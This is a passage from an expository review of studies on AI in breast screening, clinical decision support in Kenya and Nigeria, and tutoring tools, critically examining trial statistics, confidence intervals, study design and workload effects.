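Many European screening programmes use *double reading*, in which two radiologists independently examine every mammogram. If they disagree, a third radiologist or a consensus meeting decides whether to *recall* the woman for further tests. Fewer than one woman in 100 turns out to have cancer, so radiologists spend most of their reading time on healthy women.

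Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, reviewed several ways to add an AI to this process:

- As an *independent second reader*, the AI replaces one of the two radiologists. Another radiologist or a consensus meeting settles disagreements, a step known as *arbitration*. In a riskier variant, the programme recalls every woman whom either the radiologist or the AI flags.
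- In *gatekeeper triage*, the AI clears the images with the lowest scores, and radiologists read the rest.
- In *decision-referral triage*, the AI clears the lowest scores and also recalls the women with the highest. Radiologists read those in the middle, as in the invented example above.
- In *risk allocation*, a human reads every image, but the score determines whether one or two radiologists do so.
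- With a *concurrent overlay*, the AI marks suspicious areas on the image. It has no vote, and the number of readings stays the same.

Automatic recalls and automatic clearances carry different risks. A woman whom the AI recalls by mistake will see a doctor, who can discover the error within days. If the AI wrongly clears a woman who has cancer, she may hear nothing more until she finds a lump or attends her next screening.

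The meta-analysis combined 13 studies with about 1.03 million screening examinations. In the table, a ratio of 1 means screening with AI gave the same result as the conventional programme. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

| Design | Cancers detected | Women recalled | Initial readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent second reader | 0.98 (0.92–1.05) | 1.12 (0.90–1.39) | 23% to 50% fewer |
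| Triage, including risk allocation | 1.02 (0.98–1.07) | 0.89 (0.82–0.96) | 19% to 63% fewer |
| Concurrent overlay | 1.31 (0.90–1.91) | 0.97 (0.72–1.31) | No change |
| All designs | 1.01 (0.96–1.07) | 1.00 (0.88–1.15) | Depends on the design |

Triage has the best results, with fewer recalls and about the same number of cancers detected. But the detection rates are similar partly because, according to Sossavi and colleagues, each triage study set its threshold to preserve the programme's previous sensitivity. The pooled figure therefore shows that such a threshold exists, but not that a hospital would choose the right one in advance.

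Nine of the 13 studies were simulations on old images, and two others compared results before and after a programme introduced AI. In a simulation, it is hard to check whether the AI would have been right to flag a woman whom nobody recalled at the time, because her true diagnosis may be unknown. Six of the 13 studies also counted only cancers found at screening, so they could not show whether more women developed cancer after an all-clear. The overlay result comes from just two studies, neither randomised, and its confidence interval ranges from a small drop in detection to a near doubling.

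### The MASAI trial

The only randomised trial in the meta-analysis is Sweden's MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), which tested risk allocation. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading.

In the AI group, software called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the images with scores from 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. For scores of 8 and above, the radiologists also saw the AI's marks on the image. The trial tested allocation and marks together, so its results don't show the effect of each. Radiologists also had to recall women in the top 1% of risk unless they saw an obvious false positive.

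*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) summarises the trial's three analyses. Screening with AI detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, a ratio of 1.29 (95% confidence interval 1.09 to 1.51). Radiologists made 44% fewer readings with AI.

Finding more cancers is good only if it helps women, so the trial's main outcome was the rate of *interval cancers*. These are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Some were visible on the earlier mammogram, while others grew later. They tend to be more aggressive than cancers found at screening.

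Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues published the final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*.

| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI group's interval cancer rate was 0.88 times the control group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. MASAI was a *non-inferiority* trial, designed to show that the new method is not worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed in advance. The margin was 20%, which corresponds to a ratio of 1.2. The trial narrowly met its goal because the whole confidence interval lies below 1.2.

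Lund University, which led the trial, announced "12 per cent fewer interval cancers" in *AI support in breast cancer screening*. There were 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, but this difference doesn't establish that AI reduces them. The confidence interval includes a 35% reduction and an 18% increase, and if AI had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 41% of the time. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert position paper from July 2026, also describes the reduction as non-significant.

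The increase in sensitivity is statistically significant, but most of it comes from the extra cancers found at screening. With AI, screening found 6.4 of the 7.95 known cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 of 6.76 without AI. Randomisation should give both groups about the same number of cancers, yet doctors found about 1.2 more per 1,000 women in the AI group.

Chance may explain part of this difference. For the rest, the control group must have had similar cancers that didn't surface within two years. Some would have become dangerous, and finding them early may save lives. Others might never have caused symptoms, and finding those is *overdiagnosis*, which leads to unnecessary treatment. Sensitivity rose for invasive cancers but not for those still confined to where they began, which is encouraging because invasive cancers can spread. However, Sánchez points out that none of the trial's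 analyses included breast cancer deaths or overdiagnosis as an outcome.

### How much work it saves

Double reading of 1,000 mammograms requires 2,000 readings. If the AI sends a tenth of the mammograms to two radiologists and the rest to one, the programme needs 200 + 900 = 1,100 readings. That is 45% fewer, close to the 44% reduction in the MASAI trial.

This counts only the initial readings, which are a small part of a breast radiologist's job. Hovda, Holen and Hofvind (2026), in *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI in screen-reading*, collected figures from all 16 breast centres in Norway. They allowed one minute per reading, more than the average they measured, and found that radiologists spend about 9% of their working time on initial readings. Replacing one of the two readers with AI would therefore save 4.5% of their time, or about three full-time radiologists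 across the country.

A recall takes about an hour of a radiologist's time, so additional recalls quickly use up the time saved on readings. On the Norwegian estimates, the 900 readings saved in the example would have taken 15 hours, so 15 more recalls per 1,000 women would cancel the saving. In MASAI's interim analysis, the AI group had only about one more recall per 1,000 women than the control group, well below this rough threshold. But Hovda and colleagues calculate that if AI raised Norway's recall rate from 3.2% to 5.5%, the additional work would exceed all the work saved by replacing a reader.

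### When radiologists choose whether to use the AI

Germany's PRAIM study is more than four times as large as MASAI, but it is weaker evidence that the AI caused the results. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) followed 463,094 women at 12 sites. Two radiologists read every mammogram, and each could choose image by image whether to use a viewer with AI support. An examination belonged to the AI group if at least one radiologist used that viewer.

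The software, made by Vara, tagged 57% of the images as normal. It also had a "safety net" for the 1.5% that it rated highly suspicious. If a radiologist judged one of these unsuspicious, an alert showed her the suspicious area and prompted her to reconsider. By then she had formed her own opinion, which limits automation bias.

After statistical adjustment, radiologists detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The recall rates were 37.4 per 1,000 in the AI group and 38.3 in the control group, too close to show a difference.

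The adjustment was necessary because radiologists could see which images the AI had tagged as normal before they chose a viewer. Some read the tagged images with AI support and then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because the AI viewer at first lacked a useful zoom function. As a result, a larger share of images in the AI group looked harmless, 59.4% against 53.3% in the other group. The researchers had not expected this and had to change their analysis plan to give the most weight to examinations that were about equally likely to end up in either group, given the radiologists involved and the AI's tag.

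The adjustment reversed one of the main results. Before it, the AI group had more recalls than the control group, 44.5 per 1,000 against 38.4, but afterwards it had slightly fewer. The gap in detection also widened, from 6.4 against 6.0 before the adjustment to 6.7 against 5.7 after it.

The adjusted figures may well be right. When PRAIM applied the same method to a placebo comparison, where AI could have no effect, the difference was close to zero. But the adjustment can correct only for recorded factors, and PRAIM did not record a radiologist's first impression of an image before she chose a viewer. MASAI avoids this problem through random assignment. Some of PRAIM's authors also work for Vara.

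Eisemann and colleagues also calculated that if nobody had read the images tagged as normal, the number of readings would have fallen by 57% and detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group. However, automatic clearing would have missed 20 cancers that radiologists in the AI group found among those images. The radiologists found 204 others after accepting a safety-net alert. The benefit therefore comes mainly from the alerts, and a programme could keep those while still having a human read every image.

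A human reading is a weaker safeguard if the reader expects to find nothing. Radiologists in the AI group found 1.3 cancers per 10,000 images tagged as normal, compared with 2.3 in the control group. Radiologists who saw the tag may have looked less carefully, but the figures are unadjusted and based on only 45 cancers, so chance or the choice of images might also explain the gap.

### How triage fails

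Triage systems depend on thresholds, and a software update can change which cases meet them. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms* (2026) compared two versions of an AI on Norwegian images. The older version gave the top score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, and the newer one to 93.5%. The share of interval cancers scored 10 hardly changed. A programme that sends every case scored 10 to two radiologists would send them a larger share of the screen-detected cancers after the update, even if its written rule stayed the same.

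A new scanner or a different population can also make the AI's probabilities wrong. In the invented example, the AI clears every woman whose estimated risk is below about 0.13%. Suppose that on a new scanner it estimates 0.1% for women whose real risk is 0.5%. The AI would still clear them, with an expected loss of 0.50, compared with 0.20 if a radiologist read their scans. Hovda and colleagues warn that thresholds may need to fit the local cancer rate, the women's age and breast density, the equipment and the AI model. A programme can check the fit by comparing predicted with actual cancer rates for each scanner and each group of women.

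Replacing one reader with AI can also shift work from reading to arbitration. In an Australian simulation included in the meta-analysis, it halved the readings but quadrupled the arbitrations, adding about 150 per 1,000 women. If each arbitration took as long as Hovda and colleagues allow for a Norwegian consensus discussion, the added arbitrations would take 31 hours, while the saved readings would free only 17. A single arbitrator would need less time than a consensus discussion. Using a threshold that flagged fewer women reduced the increase in arbitrations from 305% to 113%. In a prospective Swedish study, arbitrations fell by 21% when AI replaced one reader.

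Adding an AI without removing a radiologist has a more predictable downside. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 15,356 women in Germany. The AI helped find 10 cancers that both radiologists had missed, raising the total from 105 to 115. But cases sent to the consensus meeting rose from 1,403 to 2,264, and recalls from 689 to 838.

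The same study shows that automatic clearing could miss aggressive cancers. The AI gave 13 of the 115 cancers a score below 10, and four of these were *triple-negative*, an aggressive type. Two of the 13, including one of the triple-negative cancers, scored 2. A Danish simulation in the meta-analysis used the same algorithm and cleared every image with a score below 5. Under that rule, no radiologist would have seen either of the two cancers that scored 2. Under MASAI's rule, one radiologist would have read each image, but might still have missed the triple-negative cancer, since only one of the two radiologists who read that image had noticed it.

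If nobody reads the cleared images, the programme also stops collecting the human judgements that could reveal the AI's mistakes. Radiologists could read a random sample, but cancer is so rare among these images that the sample would have to be very large. In PRAIM, radiologists found 45 cancers among 262,055 images tagged as normal, so a sample of 1,000 would usually contain none, and finding ten would take about 58,000 readings. A programme therefore needs to link its records to a cancer registry and count the interval cancers among the women its AI cleared. That takes two years or more, and if the threshold was badly chosen, the AI will have cleared many more women by then.

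## AI that checks a clinician's plan

In Penda Health's Kenyan clinics, a clinician examines the patient and writes down a plan, and then a tool called AI Consult checks it for mistakes. The tool doesn't decide any cases itself, so patients can benefit only if the clinician changes something. In breast screening, by contrast, an AI can clear a woman before any radiologist sees her images.

### From the notes to the alert

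AI Consult checks the notes each time the clinical officer completes an important field and responds with a green, yellow or red signal. The software sends the notes, without the patient's name, to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model. It also sends standing instructions that summarise Kenyan treatment guidelines, describe what Penda's clinics can offer and give examples of problems for each colour.

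Along with the colour, the model gives a reason and an action to consider, in under three seconds on average. Penda preferred a fast model to one that reasons for longer, so that the advice would arrive in time. If the officer changes her plan, the model checks the new version, and a red alert usually turns yellow or green once she has dealt with the problem.

### The 2025 rollout

Between 30 January and 18 April 2025, Penda switched the tool on for about half the clinical officers, randomly chosen, in each of 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues compared nearly 40,000 visits. A panel of 108 doctors, who did not know which officers had the tool, rated the records of 5,666 of these visits. After a one-month induction period, officers with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%).

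That amounts to one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error for every 14. It also implies that the doctors found a diagnostic error in about a third of the visits without the AI, and a treatment error in more than half of them.

Nearly all the researchers worked for Penda, which built the tool, or OpenAI, which supplied the model. OpenAI also paid for the study, took part in the analysis and selected the doctors who rated the records. These doctors did not know which group each record came from, which limits the bias these ties could cause. Two doctors who rated the same record often disagreed about whether it contained an error, but random disagreement would tend to make a real difference look smaller rather than create a false one.

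The reliance on records is a more serious weakness. AI Consult prompted officers to write more, and by the end of the study their notes were typically 600 characters long, compared with 490 in the other group. The largest improvement, 32% fewer errors, was in taking the patient's history. But a reviewer can't tell whether an officer never asked about a symptom or asked and didn't write down the answer, so some of the improvement may be only in the notes.

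When Penda telephoned patients eight days after the visit, 3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better. Chance could easily explain that difference, and about 60% of patients had no recorded answers.

The cases that staff reported to Penda's safety team include two patients who died and whom the tool might have helped. One was a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat. The AI raised several red alerts, but the clinician couldn't see them because he or she was in the comparison group. The other was an infant with a fever and low oxygen, whose clinician had the tool. It recommended oxygen, but alerts did not always display properly in the first weeks, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw the recommendation.

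### A randomised trial with an inconclusive result

Four days after the rollout study ended, Agweyu and colleagues began the randomised trial in the same network. Penda staff were again among the researchers, but according to Michigan Public, the Gates Foundation paid for the trial, and PATH, a global health nonprofit, sponsored it. In the trial, 103 clinical officers saw the 9,691 enrolled patients.

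Treatment failed within 14 days for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%). The researchers compared the groups with *odds ratios*, which divide the odds of an event in the AI group by the odds in the control group. The odds are the number of people who have the event divided by the number who don't. A ratio less than 1 means that the event was less common with AI. The ratios below are adjusted for differences between clinics and between clinical officers.

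| Outcome | Adjusted odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure | 0.77 | 0.55 to 1.08 |
| Appropriate diagnosis in the notes | 1.74 | 1.28 to 2.36 |
| Comprehensive notes | 1.68 | 1.24 to 2.27 |
| Appropriate treatment plan in the notes | 1.71 | 1.25 to 2.34 |
| Correct use of antibiotics | 0.86 | 0.48 to 1.55 |
| New diagnosis of high blood pressure | 0.85 | 0.67 to 1.08 |
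| Diagnosis of malnutrition in children | 0.91 | 0.50 to 1.64 |

The family physicians on the panel clearly preferred the notes that officers wrote with AI. The result for treatment failure is harder to interpret, because the AI group had slightly more failures but the adjusted odds ratio was well below 1.

For example, suppose one clinic treats mostly mild illnesses and another treats sicker patients. A study randomly assigns clinicians, not patients, to work with or without AI, and the clinicians with AI happen to see most of the patients at the second clinic.

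| Treatment failures | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with milder cases | 35 of 3,500 (1.0%) | 12 of 1,500 (0.8%) |
| Clinic with sicker patients | 45 of 1,500 (3.0%) | 84 of 3,500 (2.4%) |
| Both clinics | 80 of 5,000 (1.6%) | 96 of 5,000 (1.9%) |

In each clinic, patients do better with AI, with an odds ratio for failure of about 0.8. But when the clinics are combined, the AI group has more failures because it includes more of the sicker patients. Statisticians call this reversal *Simpson's paradox*. Adjusting for the clinic gives the fairer answer here because it compares patients at the same clinic.

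The Kenyan trial had a similar imbalance. The Pipeline clinic had 585 patients in the control group and 90 in the AI group, while Zimmerman had 401 and 1,088. The adjusted ratio is therefore a better guide than the raw rates. The mix of clinics may only partly explain why the adjusted and raw results differ, since the analysis also adjusted for individual officers.

Even so, the result is inconclusive. The confidence interval runs from 45% lower odds of treatment failure to 8% higher odds. In absolute terms, Agweyu and colleagues estimate between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients. Michigan Public reported a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. That figure is the adjusted estimate, and readers could easily conclude from it that fewer patients in the AI group had bad outcomes, when the unadjusted count was slightly higher in that group.

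Some features of the trial may have hidden a benefit. Officers from both groups worked in the same clinics and could learn from each other. Penda had also offered an earlier version of AI Consult in all its clinics in 2024, so officers in the control group may already have picked up some of its advice.

### Good advice that clinicians don't take

The panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial. It rated 49.4% of the advice as definitely safe and appropriate and 42.4% as mostly so, a total of 91.8%. It rated 4.2% as somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel judged 71.6% of their decisions about the advice to be unjustified.

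Outright rejections can't account for most of the unjustified decisions, because there were only 232 of them. Even if the panel had faulted every rejection and all 195 cases of full agreement, at least 289 unjustified decisions must have come from clinicians who followed the advice in part. For example, a clinician might order the test that the AI recommended but keep the drug it warned against.

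The clinicians may sometimes have had good reasons that the panel could not see. One officer in the 2025 study complained that the AI marked injections red even after the notes said the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep medicine down. The review also covered only red alerts, so it left out mistakes that the AI had marked green. The 2025 study's safety reports included the case of a woman in early pregnancy who received a drug that is unsafe at that stage, and the tool had not suggested a safer alternative.

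*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the first version of the tool, which worked only when a clinician clicked a button, and found a more worrying pattern. Doctors examined 1,469 records from 2024 and found harmful advice in 115 of them, or 7.8%. Clinicians acted on 58% of the harmful advice but only 22% of the beneficial advice. They seem to have done the reverse of the doctor in the X-ray example from the second section, who improved on the AI's score by accepting good advice more often than bad.

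The contrast is probably exaggerated. The researchers found that most of the cases with major safety concerns involved omissions, such as the AI endorsing a wrong treatment that the clinician had already chosen. A clinician who only kept her own plan could therefore be counted as having followed harmful advice. These omissions are still a problem, because the AI is meant to catch the clinician's mistakes.

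The tool also misread some local details. It took "FGC", a clinician's abbreviation for "fair general condition", to mean female genital circumcision. It flagged a blood oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, although that level can be normal in Nairobi, which is about 1,800 metres above sea level. Clinicians told other researchers that they trusted the tool less when its answers were poorly adapted to local conditions, which may help explain why they ignored so much of its good advice.

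### Alert fatigue and falling use

If clinicians have to ask a tool for help, they may not ask when they need it most. Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, found that use of the original button rose from 4% to 47% of visits over eight months. Clinicians used it for difficult cases and often skipped it when a case looked familiar. Njeri thought the boy with the heart defect had a cold, so his case looked familiar, and she would have had little reason to click the button in the old version.

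Checking every visit solves that problem but creates another, *alert fatigue*, which is the tendency to stop paying attention to warnings when there are too many, especially if many are unhelpful. At the start of the 2025 rollout, about 45% of visits had at least one part where the AI's first response was red. Njeri told reporters that clinicians may see five or six patients an hour. At that rate, a pop-up would interrupt two or three visits an hour.

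Penda changed several features to make the alerts more tolerable:

- It stopped the tool from demanding a fuller medical history than its clinicians normally record, but kept red alerts for missing vital signs such as temperature.
- It fixed a fault that ran a new check whenever a clinician dismissed a red alert, which could set off another alert while she was still typing.
- It added a green tick, because clinicians who saw nothing on the screen were waiting in case an alert was on its way.

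Better design wasn't enough on its own. During the first month, clinicians with the tool left red problems unresolved almost as often as those without it, at 35% to 40% of visits in both groups. Penda then told each clinician how often they left red problems unresolved and how they compared with their colleagues, and it appointed experienced users to coach the others. The share fell to about 20% in the AI group and stayed near 40% in the comparison group. The reduction in treatment errors was also larger after the first month, at 13%, compared with a statistically uncertain 4% during it.

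The improvements in the 2025 study therefore came from the tool and a management campaign together. A clinic that only installs the software will probably improve less. In the randomised trial, the researchers added no incentives to use AI Consult, which may be another reason its effect on patients was unclear.

Pressure to clear red alerts can also encourage clinicians to write notes that satisfy the AI's checks. Korom and colleagues had both doctors and a newer OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, rate the records. The AI group had 13% fewer treatment errors by the doctors' ratings and 22% fewer by GPT-4.1's ratings. Korom and colleagues suggest the difference may arise because a language model had already been assessing the notes as clinicians wrote them.

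Responding to alerts also takes time. In the 2025 study, the median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with AI Consult and 13.0 minutes without it, but in the trial, the median was 11 minutes in both groups.

Use fell more clearly in an emergency department. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) describes a four-week trial of SHAKED, a decision-support tool built on several language models. The trial covered 1,138 patients in two parallel units, one with the tool and one without. Expert reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled answers clinically appropriate, yet doctors' use of the tool fell from 68% to 30% over the study. Patients stayed for 4.9 hours in both units.

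Use also fell within shifts. With each hour a doctor had worked, the odds of opening the tool fell by 28%. At that rate, a doctor who opened it for 60% of patients at the start of a shift would open it for about 17% after six hours. Yesil attributes this to fatigue, which is plausible, but the department may also have been busier later in shifts. Doctors were more likely to use the tool for radiology consultations, so they seem to have saved it for cases where they expected it to help.

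These doctors mostly stopped opening the tool, whereas Penda's clinicians had to acknowledge each red alert but could still ignore the advice. A hospital that measures only clicks would not notice clinicians ignoring the advice after acknowledging an alert.

### The same idea in Nigeria

Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) tested a similar second opinion at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, and compared it with the judgement of a doctor who had examined the same patient. Their working paper, *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, has not been peer-reviewed.

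In each of 660 visits, a community health worker with a three-year diploma examined the patient and wrote a plan. A language model commented on the plan, and the health worker then revised it. An on-site doctor independently examined and treated the patient, so the AI's advice never affected anyone's care. Afterwards, the doctor rated the original and revised plans without knowing which was which. During the opening weeks, a software fault always showed doctors the original plan first, so the blinded comparison uses only the 491 later visits.

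In response to the AI's advice, health workers changed the planned tests in 33% of cases, the diagnosis in 41% and the prescriptions in 54%. They said the AI helped them provide better care in 95% of visits.

The on-site doctors saw little improvement. They found an error in 64% of the original plans, and the share was only 0.9 percentage points lower for the revised plans, a difference that chance could explain. The share of plans that lacked a necessary medicine fell by 2.5 points, from 38%. However, tests that the doctors considered of little use rose from 8 to about 10 per 100 patients.

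To check the plans without relying on anyone's opinion, the researchers offered laboratory tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anaemia to patients with relevant symptoms. The AI led health workers to order 27 more anaemia tests, and one (4%) was positive. In the wider testing, 11% of patients had anaemia, so the AI was not directing the extra tests to the right people.

The AI's advice also led health workers to remove 30 unnecessary malaria tests and one that would have been positive. In that case, the AI had told the health worker to make sure the test was positive before treating the patient, but the health worker deleted the test and kept the drug.

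The researchers used another language model to judge whether each of the AI's suggestions would bring the health worker's plan closer to the on-site doctor's. The AI made almost four suggestions per patient on average, and 53% would have brought the plan closer. Health workers accepted about 37% of those and 34% of the ones that would have moved the plan further away. By this measure they could barely tell good advice from bad, though the measure is imperfect because a suggestion can differ from the doctor's plan and still be reasonable.

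Incomplete notes explain some of the poor advice. When the researchers gave the AI the doctor's description of each patient instead of the health worker's, its suggestions about tests improved. But it still made more than one suggestion per patient that would have moved the plan away from the doctor's.

### Why reviewers and treating doctors disagree

Three academic doctors reviewed the written plans for 59 of the patients and were much more favourable to the AI. The table shows how often each group found an error.

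| Who rated the plans | Plans with an error before AI advice | Change after AI advice |
|---|---|---|
| Academic doctors, 59 patients | 63% | 15.8 points fewer |
| On-site doctors, the same 59 patients | 93% | 3.6 points fewer (not significant) |
| On-site doctors, all 450 patients with ratings | 64% | 0.9 points fewer (not significant) |

Abaluck and colleagues chose the 59 patients because the on-site doctor saw either serious harm in the original plan or a large difference between the two plans. The figures are useful for comparing the two groups of doctors, but because the sample was not random, they don't show how academic reviewers would have judged all the patients.

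People who review medical records can see only what someone wrote down. Suppose a man has a headache and a weak left arm, but the clinician never asks about the arm. Her notes describe a simple headache, and her plan to give him painkillers fits them. A reviewer would have no reason to object, but a doctor who watched the man struggle with his shirt buttons would suspect a stroke. An AI that reads the notes has the same limitation as the reviewer, so it can make the plan more consistent with the notes without making it any better for the patient.

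This problem probably affects the 2025 Kenyan study more than the Nigerian one. The doctors who rated Penda's records had only the clinician's account, while the academic doctors in Kano also saw the on-site doctor's notes and the laboratory results. Missing information can't fully explain their disagreement.

Much of the disagreement between the academic and on-site doctors concerned patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The AI encouraged health workers to treat the condition, and the academic doctors expected more benefit from this than the on-site doctors did. The academics had four years of postgraduate training and may have better understood the risk of a stroke years later. The on-site doctors had met the patients and may have doubted that someone who came in with a cough would keep taking blood pressure tablets.

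The on-site doctors were not neutral judges either, because they had just written their own plans when they were asked to find what was missing or wrong in someone else's. They could therefore mistake a reasonable alternative for an error. Neither group could check its judgement against patient outcomes, because no patient received the treatment the health workers had planned.

### Better notes and healthier patients

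Better treatment plans may have only a small effect on how patients feel. In the 2025 Kenyan study, reviewers found treatment errors in more than half of the visits without AI, yet only about 4% of the patients who answered the follow-up call said they were not feeling better. Some of this gap comes from illnesses that clear up by themselves, and some may come from mistakes that take years to cause harm.

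Patients' behaviour can be a misleading measure of the quality of care. Korom and colleagues found that 7.9% of patients who received inappropriate medicines went elsewhere for more care, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones. The patients given inappropriate medicines may have been satisfied because they got what they wanted, so a clinic that measured its quality by how few patients went elsewhere might reward unnecessary prescriptions.

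In the randomised trial, the process measures did not all clearly improve with AI. The panel rated the treatment plans more highly, but there was no clear change in correct antibiotic use or in the diagnosis of high blood pressure and malnutrition. The Nigerian results were similar, with better ratings from the academic doctors but little improvement in testing. In the Kenyan trial, spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient, more than the 4 cents spent on the language model. The 4 cents excludes the cost of building and maintaining the tool.

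Bilal Mateen, who co-authored the Kenyan trial, told Michigan Public that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference in treatment failure. That is about 14 times as many as the Kenyan trial enrolled. Deaths and hospital admissions were even rarer, affecting 14 patients in the AI group and 17 in the control group.

A trial could be much smaller if it enrolled patients at higher risk of harm, or studied a condition whose outcome is easy to measure. For example, researchers could enrol people with high blood pressure and measure it again after six months. Fourteen days is too short to see the benefit of treatment, but six months might be enough to learn whether the academic doctors in Kano were right about the value of treating it.

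## AI that drafts or suggests and a teacher, tutor or doctor who approves

In the Kenyan and Nigerian clinics, the AI commented on a plan that a health worker had already written. Some tutors and hospital doctors instead use AI that drafts text for them, such as the next message to a pupil or the letter telling a family doctor what happened in hospital.

Two setups are common. In the first, a tutor writes her own messages but can click a button to request a suggestion. As with the first version of AI Consult, she may not click when she most needs help. In the second, called draft and approve, the AI writes every message and she must approve each one before it is sent. She always gets help this way, but the drafts also contain the AI's mistakes.

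### Suggestions that a tutor can request

In March 2024, FEV Tutor, a company that teaches American schoolchildren by text chat, gave some of its tutors a tool called Tutor CoPilot, which pupils never see. When a tutor clicks its button, the software takes the ten most recent messages and the lesson topic, replaces names with placeholders and sends the text to GPT-4. The tutor then sees three possible replies, each using a different teaching strategy, such as giving a hint or simplifying the question. She can edit a reply, ask for a new version or choose from seven more strategies.

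The model's instructions come from a method called Bridge. Researchers asked experienced teachers to think aloud about how they would respond to pupils' mistakes, then turned that reasoning into directions for the AI. In the first pilot, tutors complained that suggestions took more than 30 seconds to appear, which is a long wait for a nine-year-old.

*Tutor CoPilot* (Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) tested the button in a randomised trial with 783 tutors and 1,013 pupils, most from low-income families, in one school district in the southern United States. The researchers randomly assigned the button to tutors, and the platform matched pupils to whichever tutor was free, so the same pupil could have a tutor with the AI in one session and a tutor without it in another.

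The main result is for the *exit ticket*, a short test at the end of a lesson that pupils must pass, without the tutor's help, to move on to the next topic. Pupils passed it in 66% of sessions when the tutor had the button and in 62% when the tutor did not. The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1 to 7 percentage points for the difference.

With tutors whom the company had rated lowest before the trial, the pass rate rose from 56% to 65%. The AI may help weak tutors more than strong ones, but the trial doesn't establish this. In the model behind these figures, the benefit was about 6 points larger for the lowest-rated third of tutors than for the highest-rated third, with a standard error of 3.6 points, so chance could explain the gap.

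Tutors used the button in about 29% of the sessions where they had it. If it made no difference in the other sessions, the overall 4-point gain implies a gain of about 14 points in the sessions where they used it. But a tutor could learn a good question from the AI and ask it in a later session without clicking. Some of the gain would then come from sessions without a click, and the 14-point estimate would be too high.

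The tool cost an estimated $20 per tutor per year, partly because tutors rarely used it. Tutors who had it were somewhat more likely to ask pupils to explain their reasoning and less likely to offer generic praise. In interviews, some tutors said they had to simplify suggestions that were "too smart" for the child's age.

An earlier version of *Tutor CoPilot* (Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) reported 900 tutors and 1,800 pupils, more than the 2025 version. The 900 includes every tutor the researchers assigned to a group, even those who left before the launch or never taught a pupil from the district. The 2025 version counts only tutors and pupils who took part in at least one relevant session. The 1,800 must come from an even wider count, because the district had identified only 1,534 eligible pupils. The gains of 4 and 9 points are the same in both versions. The earlier abstract also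 reported that tutors with the AI gave away the answer less often, but that difference is no longer statistically significant in the 2025 analysis.

It is unknown whether the pupils learned more mathematics over the year. Wang and colleagues had planned to use year-end test scores as their main outcome, but most pupils had few sessions with a tutor who had the button, and the scores showed no significant effect. The researchers estimate that a full year with the tool might raise scores by 0.024 standard deviations, and that a trial would need about 16,000 pupils to confirm such a small gain. One member of the research team worked part-time for FEV Tutor to build the tool into its platform.

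### Drafts that a tutor must approve

Google and Eedi, a mathematics platform that British schools use, tested the stricter arrangement in five secondary schools in May and June 2025. Their report, *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team, Google and Eedi, 2025), covers 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 and 17 tutors.

On Eedi, a pupil who gets the first question of a unit wrong receives help before trying again. The trial randomly assigned each pupil to either prewritten hints or live tutoring by chat. Each tutoring session was also randomly assigned at its start to have its messages written by a human tutor or drafted by LearnLM, a Google model trained for teaching. LearnLM received the question, the pupil's wrong answer and an explanation of the likely misconception, with instructions to ask guiding questions instead of giving the answer. A tutor reviewed every draft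 and was supposed to revise it until she would be happy to send it herself.

| Outcome | Prewritten hint | Human tutor | LearnLM with a tutor's approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on the second attempt | 65.4% (63.8–66.9) | 91.2% (88.5–93.6) | 93.0% (90.4–95.3) |
| At least one correct answer after help | 86.8% (85.7–88.0) | 94.9% (92.6–96.8) | 95.4% (93.1–97.1) |
| Correct on the first question of the next topic | 56.2% (54.2–58.2) | 60.7% (55.8–65.4) | 66.2% (61.1–71.2) |

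The brackets show 95% *credible intervals*. Given the data and the statistical model's assumptions, the true value has a 95% probability of being inside the interval.

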